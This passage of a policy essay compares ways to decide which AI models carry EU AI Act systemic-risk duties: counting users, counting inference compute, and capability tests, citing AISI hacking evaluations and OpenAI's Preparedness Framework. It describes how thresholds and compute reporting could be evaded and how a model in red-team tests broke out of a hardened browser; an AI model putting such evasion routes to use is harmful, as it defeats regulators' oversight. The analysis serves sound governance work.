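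Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That is probably right if a model has fifty million users and the threshold is five million, but less likely for a model near the threshold. The authority can't remove the overlaps because it receives only totals, and collecting users' names would seriously intrude on their privacy.

APIs cause the opposite error. The cloud company sees 5,000 customers, although 900,000 people use the model through one of them, the learning app. Röttger and colleagues correct this by making the app report its own users, but that works only for businesses large enough to report. If 900 apps with 1,000 users each replaced the learning app, and the reporting threshold were 5,000 users, none of them would report. The total would fall to 2,345,000, about a fifth below the real number. The study does not discuss this case, which could be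 common if many small companies build products on the same model.

Model versions cause a similar problem. Röttger and colleagues want counts for exact versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If a company spread twelve million users evenly over four versions, each would have three million, and none would reach a threshold of five million. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Counting users that way would combine the four versions if they came from one run, but someone who used two versions in a month would be counted twice unless the host removed the duplicate.

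### Why not use public figures or surveys?

Röttger and colleagues considered and rejected several figures that a regulator could gather without the companies' help: downloads from Hugging Face, search volume, stars on the software site GitHub, news coverage, citations and mentions on social media. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because one company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and a thousand researchers can download it and never run it. Closed models have no download counts at all. Searches for a model's name may rise because of a scandal, and a company could easily inflate its mentions on forums. None of these figures shows how many people in the EU used the model last month, or when that number fell.

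They also rejected surveys. People generally know that they use ChatGPT, but not which model answers them, and the AI Act applies to the model. Even if people knew, the authority would need a large representative sample across the member states, perhaps every month, because a model's popularity changes quickly. Hosts can already see which model they serve to whom.

This leaves the regulator dependent on what companies report. Röttger and colleagues argue that most hosts already track usage and that reporting it would cost little. But they do not say how an authority would check the figures, and they explicitly leave open whether the AI Act lets an authority demand them. The legal gap is considerable because many hosts would not be providers as the Act defines the term.

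### Choosing the numbers

Röttger and colleagues give only orders of magnitude for the thresholds. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of hosts. The authority could later adjust it to capture, say, 90% of all users or the hundred largest hosts. They suggest that the trigger threshold might be in the millions, so that it covers only the most widely used models.

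They can't be more precise because almost nobody outside the companies knows how users are distributed across hosts and models. They expect a few hosts to serve most people and a few models to have many millions of users each, while many others have far fewer. They propose starting the reporting several months before setting the trigger threshold, so that the threshold can be based on the data. This is sensible, but companies would have to report before anyone could tell them what the reports would lead to.

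A model's monthly user count may fall after the model is designated as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must wait at least six months after the decision to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The delay would keep a model from moving in and out of the systemic-risk class with each month's figures.

### Can reach be enough on its own?

A good user count is useful only if the AI Act lets the Commission act on it. Röttger and colleagues argue that the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, and they propose it as one criterion among others. It is harder to say whether reach alone would be enough for the Commission to act on a model of ordinary ability.

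Recital 111 of the EU AI Act supports the view that reach alone could make a model a systemic risk, because it offers reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, and the examples given include false and discriminatory content. But in the AI Act Service Desk's copy of Recital 111, the sentence offering the alternative begins "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", so it can also be cited for the opposite view.

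Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot override them. *Article 3*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the law, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The definition includes reach only as one way such a risk can significantly affect the EU market. Under this wording, a popular model without frontier abilities does not present systemic risk.

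Hacker and colleagues come to that conclusion reluctantly. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, since the risk must also be significant and able to spread along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model. The dispute then turns on the word "specific", which they think could have three meanings:

- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk. That would exclude discrimination, but also help with cyberattacks, which older models can already give, so very little would be left.
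- The risk is much greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if new models gave attackers far more of it than old ones.
- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Writing fluent text is such an ability, so the harms of wide use would qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third meaning but think the law uses the second. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. Article 51 also ties these capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if they included an ability as common as writing text.

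Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, although the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. They reason partly that companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more. This argument treats reach as something that makes advanced models riskier, so it does not help a regulator who is worried about a popular but mediocre model. They see at best a narrow case for treating false answers as a systemic risk. They cite a study in which GPT-3.5 produced invented information at a rate of 40% and the more advanced GPT-4 at 29%, though an advanced model may still do more harm because its errors sound more convincing.

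The strongest argument for counting users comes from Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. If designation always required frontier abilities, the words "or an impact" and the two user criteria in Annex XIII would add almost nothing. In its guidelines, the Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models but repeats that it may designate a model for an equivalent impact, without explaining how the two fit together.

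The Act also does not settle how much weight reach should have. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, notes that it is unclear whether the Commission must consider all the criteria in Annex XIII or may select some, and that the Act does not explain how to weigh them against each other. Even people who want the Commission to use designation more boldly tend to argue from a model's capabilities rather than its reach. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission may designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, on the ground that it has high-impact capabilities.

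Article 51 still makes more sense if reach alone is enough to designate a model, but a company that challenged such a designation would have a serious argument from Article 3. The Commission would have a stronger legal position if it first used reach to designate a very popular model close to the frontier, because it could also cite the model's capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues would rather legislators changed the law to define systemic risk without mentioning the most advanced models, and then decided separately which models should carry the extra duties. At present, a model can leave the systemic-risk class because a rival has released a better one, even if just as many people use it and its faults are the same. A user count would avoid this problem, since a rival's release would change the count only if users left.

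### What 10,000 business users prove

In the passage of Annex XIII that Röttger and colleagues quote, the only number for reach is 10,000 registered business users, at which a model is presumed to have high impact. Reach is one of seven criteria, so having that many users does not establish that the model has high-impact capabilities or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

Annex XIII's figure of 10,000 business users also measures something different from the reach that Röttger and colleagues want to count. Ten thousand firms with three people each using a model would meet the presumption with 30,000 users, far below a trigger threshold in the millions. A chat app with five million private users and 200 business customers would not meet it, and the Annex gives no number for end-users. The Annex's condition is that the model has been "made available" to the businesses, which doesn't clearly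 require any of them to use it. Read literally, this might cover a model that a cloud company adds to a catalogue open to 10,000 business customers, even if only fifty ever try it.

The number of business users is better evidence of how a model's faults could spread. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the horizontal spread of harm among a platform's users, which the Digital Services Act covers, from the vertical spread of a model's faults into the products that other companies build on it. Having ten thousand business customers suggests that vertical spread is possible, but it is weak evidence of how many people are affected, because a single customer may be a one-person consultancy or a bank with millions of clients.

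### Objections to a reach trigger

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based only on reach would widen the law's focus from frontier models to popular but less capable ones, and might distract from what some people see as the most critical risks. They reply that the harms of reach are distinct and already occurring, and that the threshold can be set high enough to select only the most popular models. If those are mostly frontier models, as Heim and Koessler expect, the trigger would add few new ones, which would limit both the distraction and the benefit.

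A second worry is the burden on companies. Hundreds of hosts would have to send a monthly file, which is a modest demand if they already hold the figures. Far fewer developers would take on the full duties for models with systemic risk, but those duties cost far more. The reporting threshold spares small hosts the monthly file, but only a well-chosen trigger threshold can protect developers from the full duties.

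The authority would also need staff who understand social bias as well as hacking and biological weapons. Röttger and colleagues warn that this could strain its resources, and that rules about bias may be more contentious in places where people see bias as a political rather than a technical matter. They don't answer either concern and leave policymakers to weigh them.

The hardest objection is that the duties may not suit risks such as bias. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which its drafters wrote mainly with frontier abilities in mind. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft, where all four selected risks came from such abilities. They concede that some duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do little about bias, but they consider most of the duties general enough to work for both kinds of risk. For example,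 a provider must write a report on its model's risks and could include tests for bias in it.

The final Code, published in July 2025, makes that reply look optimistic. Hacker and colleagues report that it specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although the Code mentions it elsewhere as something to consider when identifying risks. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which other systemic risks their model poses, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will change much in practice. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to Röttger and colleagues' political example, though their concern is unintended slant. A provider whose model the Commission designated for its reach might therefore spend heavily on security against theft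 and do very little about the biases that led to the designation.

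## The case for counting inference compute

Counting users does not show how much compute each of them uses. One customer may ask a chatbot for a recipe while another uses far more inference compute by setting the same model to work all day looking for flaws in a company's network. People who propose counting inference compute don't always separate compute per task from total volume. An attacker who spends fifty million tokens (the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write) on one target adds almost nothing to the volume of a popular service, while a company that translates a billion short messages adds a great deal without making the model more capable.

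### What more compute per task buys

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten therefore has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 99.5% chance in fifty.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares this approach with majority voting, where the model's most frequent answer wins. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one only a tenth of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Hackers can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so extra attempts help them.

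In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which measures how larger inference budgets affect success on hacking tasks. AISI and the company Irregular each ran part of their private test collections with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Each time AISI doubled the token budget, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more than older ones. Runs at the highest limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

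Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that developers may not bother to evade training thresholds through inference, because every interaction would become more expensive. That is a good reason for a company serving millions of people to hold back, but an attacker needs the expensive answer only once and can easily afford $10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the tests to other kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%, and budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance on maths and academic questions by about 22%. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code.

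The same study estimates time horizons for hacking. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. In a related analysis, AISI says the longest task in its collection is 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be partly an extrapolation. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the collection can't be used to measure what a larger budget would add for those models.

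Longer tasks also need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Its rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Those estimates rise much faster than task length, so I would rely on the direction of the trend and not the numbers. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

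Earlier puzzle results show that extra inference compute can bring only small gains. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on visual reasoning puzzles, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The score rose 11.8 points over a little more than seven doublings of compute, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

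### Adding training and inference together

If a developer can replace training with inference, a law could count both. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request than suits the model's size makes up for about 100 times less training compute. After that, gains usually level off, except in maths and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times more makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

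They illustrate the rule with a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raises the compute per request to 10^15 FLOP, they treat the model as if its training had taken 10^26 FLOP, well past the European threshold. They describe this increase as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it is four. A rise to 10^14 would give the result they intend. They also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the trade-off between training and inference compute.

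Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a simpler formula:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The logarithms match the test results, in which performance rises by similar steps each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute counts, but the proposal doesn't give their values. Only their ratio affects how models rank, so a can be set to 1. If a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, which is within the range that Pistillo and Villalobos give, then b is two-thirds.

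Suppose a large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 FLOP per task, while a small one took 10^24 and uses 10^18. At 10^11 FLOP per token, the large model uses 10,000 tokens per task and the small one uses 10 million. The last column of the table gives a possible legal threshold, the score of a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 per task.

| Weight on inference (b) | Large model, short tasks | Small model, long tasks | Possible legal threshold |
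|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| 1/2 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| 2/3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 |

The AI Act currently gives inference no weight, so the small model falls below the threshold. It would cross the threshold if the weight on inference, b, exceeded one-third. It would tie with the large model at two-thirds and overtake it above that. The choice of weight therefore largely determines which models the law covers.

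No single weight is right for every task. HealthBench results suggest a value near zero once a model has its usual budget, while the hacking tests suggest a substantial one. The right value also changes over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In addition, the formula has no ceiling, although real gains often level off. With b at two-thirds, a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train would reach the threshold by using 10^18 FLOP on each task. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 at the end of 2024, and many of them may be unable to do anything dangerous on any budget.

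It is also unclear whether the inference figure in the formula should be the most compute a provider allows, the amount a typical user consumes, or the amount allowed in an official test. Elsewhere in their paper, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use the same symbol for compute summed over many tasks. If a regulator read it that way, a model's score would rise as more people used the model, even if its capabilities stayed the same. The formula helps show how much a training-only count can miss, but it isn't precise enough to decide who has legal duties.

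### How much computing a popular model does

Inference volume is a better measure than training compute of how much a model is used. It was already large before chatbots became popular. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite company reports that inference accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and that Meta put the inference share for its language model at 65% in 2022.

To estimate a model's inference compute, a regulator needs the number of tokens and the compute per token. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter the model uses, plus the compute for attention, which relates each token to the text before it. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only those active parameters. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs 2 × 49 billion, or about 10^11, FLOP per token, excluding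 attention. At a trillion tokens a day, it uses 10^23 FLOP a day and reaches 10^25 in 100 days. That would take about 3,700 Nvidia A100 processors running at full rated speed, and more in practice because inference often leaves chips partly idle.

Large companies process far more than a trillion tokens a day. In October 2025, Google reported about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 43 trillion a day. OpenAI said that its API alone processed 6 billion a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. At 10^11 FLOP per token, Google would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days and OpenAI's API in about twelve. The real compute could be several times lower, though still very large, because both totals combine many models, some of them much smaller than the one in the example. The totals may also include text that a service has already processed and stored, which takes little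 compute to reuse.

A law can't reuse the training threshold for inference volume, because training ends but inference continues for as long as people use the model. If a law added training and inference compute, a popular model would cross 10^25 FLOP within weeks and a little-used one perhaps after several years, with no change in either model. A threshold for inference volume needs to be a rate, such as tokens per month.

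Tokens also seem to me a better unit than FLOP for this purpose. Making a model run on half the compute does not halve its effect on the world. Companies already bill by the token, whereas converting tokens into FLOP requires the number of active parameters, which many developers keep secret. But a token from a weak model counts the same as one from a strong model.

Inference volume also captures automated use that user counts miss. Under the method that Röttger and colleagues propose, a company that runs 100,000 automated agents through one account is a single API user. If the concern is how much work a model does, those agents should count. The same would apply to agents working inside the developer's own laboratory, if a law extended to them.

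The same volume of inference can go to very different kinds of work. A trillion tokens could be a billion conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 100,000 tasks of 10 million tokens each, about the size of a difficult hacking test. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the tension between these two uses in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). With a fixed stock of chips, a developer whose model needs 100 times as much compute per task can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Using more compute to get more capable answers can therefore mean running fewer copies of the model, at least until chips become cheaper or more plentiful.

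Ord also separates the inference that serves users from the inference that developers use to train better models. Thresholds based on training compute become much less useful if developers get their gains from inference after release. Inference used to produce training data is easier to include in a training-compute total, and the AI Act already counts it.

### Cloud companies as reporters

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, proposes counting all the compute used to develop and run a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model. Closed models, whose parameters are kept private, usually run in the cloud, so he would require cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to track inference. They would report to the regulator when a model's inference compute exceeded its training compute by a set amount, unless the work had been authorised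 or the customer was a trusted party. The regulator could then investigate what the compute was for.

A hacking attempt can use far less compute than Caputo's threshold. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, the same amount of inference is about 100 trillion tokens, at 10^11 FLOP each. A hacking attempt of 50 million tokens uses 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or one two-millionth of that. Cloud companies would report the largest services and heaviest customers but would never notice the attempt. Caputo concedes that his scheme might fail because dangerous uses may not need enough compute to stand out from safe ones. AISI's $10 runs suggest that he was right to doubt it, at least for hacking.

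*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, finds that no regime attaches a duty to inference, but it considers only the AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and a British code with no statutory basis. It leaves out the American state laws, even though their thresholds also count training compute.

Ansari's main contribution is a list of twenty mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring it, seven for verifying reports and seven for enforcing rules. The evidence comes mainly from the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari rates fifteen as currently deployable, meaning only that a major provider already sells or uses the basic technology. These include token counting, access controls and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself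 and wants to deceive the regulator. A second person rated seven of the twenty, and rated two that Ansari lists as deployable one step more cautiously.

A cloud company that offers a model through an API could report its inference volume with little new technology. All four services already record how many tokens the customer sent and received in each request, and they count hidden reasoning tokens separately. The company could add these up by model and month, much as Röttger and colleagues want hosts to do for users. To convert the total into FLOP, it would also need a figure for compute per token from the developer. Lawmakers would have to decide who reports when a cloud company sells another developer's model, since otherwise the cloud company and the developer might both report the same tokens.

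Counting inference compute is harder when a customer rents chips and runs its own model on them, because the cloud company may never see the tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier study by Ansari, lists what the company does record: the type and number of chips, the hours, the power they draw and the network traffic. Multiplying chips by hours and rated speed gives the most compute the customer could have used, but doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or running one. In one set of tests, software that looked at signals such as power use identified training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also divide the work among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total, and models run on private hardware would not appear in any of the reports.

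### What the reports would reveal

The risk to privacy depends on how much detail the regulator asks for. A monthly total for each model would reveal little about any individual, but a total for each customer could reveal that a start-up is growing quickly, that a bank has begun automating its work or that a company is about to launch a product. Regulators could keep these figures confidential, but businesses would reasonably worry about leaks.

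Neither kind of total shows whether the work is dangerous. Someone has to find out what the customer is doing, which is why Caputo calls his proposal more intrusive than checking for large training runs. A training run is one long job by an identifiable company, whereas inference includes people's medical questions, legal problems and private letters. *Beyond Training* warns that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly, and that the law on it lags behind the technology.

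Some companies already keep this information temporarily to detect abuse. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google normally keeps its logs for 90. Approved customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none of their content. If the law made cloud companies keep records longer or hand them to the authorities, these arrangements might have to end.

A less intrusive idea relies on mixture-of-experts models, which activate different groups of parameters for different requests. A cloud company could record which groups were active and infer whether a customer was mostly writing code or looking up facts, without anyone reading the text. Ansari thinks this could be feasible within two or three years, but none of the companies offers it now. It would still reveal something about each customer's business, and it may not distinguish coding for an attack from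 other coding.

### Why inference makes an awkward trigger

Developers can't measure inference volume before release. They can forecast it, since they have to reserve chips, but the actual volume depends on how many customers arrive. Volume could trigger duties that make sense after release, such as monitoring for misuse, reporting incidents or planning for a fault that affects many customers at once.

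Heavy use may also be harmless. Most of a trillion daily tokens could be used to summarise meetings or sort customer complaints, and a threshold high enough to exclude such use would also exclude a small group using the model for attacks. Caputo's exemption for trusted parties would reduce the number of reports, but someone would have to decide whom to trust, and large established companies would probably qualify most easily.

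Compute per task has a different problem, because users decide how much to use. A provider can limit the tokens in one request, but a customer can divide a task into many requests, save notes between them or try again from another account. AISI kept its long tests going with a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could continue beyond its normal memory, and customers can build similar tools. Limits on requests per account help, but Ansari rates them as only partly effective in four of the six cases where they apply.

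Compute per task makes more sense as a condition for testing than as a trigger by itself. AISI now runs models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes, so that readers can tell a weak model from a strong one that ran out of tokens. It is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. A tester could use the low point to set the budget, although an attacker who badly wants one success may spend well beyond it.

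## The case for capability tests

However regulators adjust the training-compute count, whether by adding fine-tuning, discounting distillation or giving weight to inference, they are still inferring what a model can do from the compute used on it. A capability test measures this directly. For example, a tester gives the model a set of hacking tasks and counts how many it completes. The result means the same thing whether the skill came from a huge training run, from copying a stronger model or from fifty million tokens of reasoning on each task.

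If lawmakers fear models that can break into networks or help people make pathogens, the most direct rule covers models that can do those things. It would apply to a small model with those abilities but not to a large one without them. It would also let lawmakers match requirements to the danger, so a model that can hack but knows little biology would need safeguards only against hacking. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can rerun a test to check the result, whereas verifying a compute total may mean monitoring the developer's computers.

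A law could go further and regulate risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives ease of evaluation as a practical reason for stopping at capabilities. A tester can establish that a model writes working attack code without estimating how many criminals will use it or how good their targets' defences are. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They warn that focusing on rare, advanced skills neglects harms such as large-scale discrimination, which an ordinary model can cause.

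### What Newsom objected to

Governor Newsom made the best-known political case for the idea when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill, which identified very large models by training compute and cost, would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that the key question in the debate was whether to use those figures or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

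That passage supports capability tests, but the rest of the message does not. Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. These depend on how people use a model, so testing the model cannot reveal them. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. A capability trigger would do the same, since a model that passed a hacking test would still be subject to the rules when sorting email.

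In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that Newsom had criticized it in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which again uses training compute as a trigger.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 included something like a capability trigger. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the version of 16 May 2024, which covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would still have covered a developer that used better algorithms to reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute. The legislature replaced it with a plain compute and cost threshold.

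### A definition that moves with the frontier

The California draft set a fixed threshold at the ability of a 2024 model, while the AI Act's threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

Under a fixed line, the number of covered models grows each year as more developers reach the 2024 standard, and eventually most serious developers have duties. The European definition keeps the list short, but like a compute threshold that rises with the frontier, it can drop a model that is as dangerous as before.

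The definition also leaves most of the measuring undone. It doesn't settle how many models count as "the most advanced", which capabilities to compare or how close a model must come to match. Read strictly, it might cover only the single best model at each skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this as handing the scope of the term to technical experts, at a time when researchers still dispute whether their tests measure what they claim to. (Construct validity is the name for that property. An exam in medical vocabulary has poor construct validity as a test of whether someone can treat patients.)

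### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) make the fullest attempt to turn the definition into a procedure in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, one of the outside studies for the Joint Research Centre. They suggest six existing benchmarks. To save effort, a developer would run them in stages and stop as soon as its model fell below a minimum score. They stress that the minimums are only illustrative.

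| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Stage | Minimum to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer general-knowledge questions with ten options each | 1 | 65% |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 2 | 40% |
| MATH level 5 | Solve the hardest problems in a mathematics collection | 2 | 45% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 3 | None |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of 500 tasks | Repair faults in real software | 3 | None |
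| MLE-bench, reduced version | Do machine-learning engineering | 3 | None |

The next job is to combine the results into one number. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, and a statistical method called principal component analysis makes use of this. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried it with four of the benchmarks on 33 models, and a single sum accounted for 69% of the variation. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the sum is:

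score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests, for a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The weights look unequal mainly because scores are more spread out on some tests than on others. Once the method adjusts for that, each test contributes between 23% and 26%, so a plain average would rank the models much the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer an equal-weight version as an alternative that the public could follow more easily.

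The formula only ranks models. To set a threshold, the regulator chooses a reference model that it considers just advanced enough, and every model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, as of February 2025, and by July thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference were o1-preview, the closest model to o1 in their table, only two models would qualify, and the other seven would leave the class although their capabilities hadn't changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the tests and the threshold every six months, so companies could face such a change twice a year.

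They also checked how stable the ranking is. When they added random errors of about five percentage points to the scores, roughly 4% of the pairs of models changed places. They consider that clearly good enough for practical purposes. It is good enough for ranking models, but small errors matter more to a company whose model is near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and about 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over the threshold.

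A bigger problem in the trial was that a test went wrong for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Bommasani and colleagues list R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the fault and say there may be others. The score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, may be wrong too. It has 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, against 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly because Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with estimates. They present the trial as a proof of concept, and a regulator would run the tests with more care. But a regulator that had relied on R1's result would have exempted one of the strongest models then available.

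Tests of general ability don't capture every danger either. The protein-design model ESM3 can't take a general-knowledge exam, so it would never get past the first stage. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* instead relies on peer-reviewed evidence that the model was at the frontier of its field, and on the help it could give at certain stages of making a biological weapon. ESM3 is the kind of small, specialised model Newsom had in mind, and a basket of tests built for chatbots misses it just as a compute threshold does.

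### Levels that developers set for themselves

AI companies have used a different sort of capability trigger for several years. They name a dangerous ability in advance and commit to extra safeguards once a model has it. By mid-2024 three companies had published such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider the risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

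OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and has since reduced it to two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

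A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its actions during training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the level. The company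 began releasing it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI based the decision partly on benchmarks and partly on expert work that benchmarks would not measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did far better on that version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In separate expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

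A level like this describes a danger, whereas the Joint Research Centre proposal depends on a model's rank. Astra will still meet the Critical definition when ten other models do. The lower High level works the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, including the two cheaper ones. A trigger that covers only the most advanced models could easily miss the cheapest of the three.

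The drawback is that the company writes the definition, chooses the tests, judges the results and can change all of them. A group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework, and when the company revised it, it removed persuasion and said it would handle that risk by other means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the document gives no details of the capability tests. Some definitions leave a lot to judgement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful" extra help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and two honest assessors could disagree about what is meaningful. Companies can work with that vagueness in a policy they apply to themselves, but a court reviewing a fine would find it much harder.

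### Can a test result carry legal weight?

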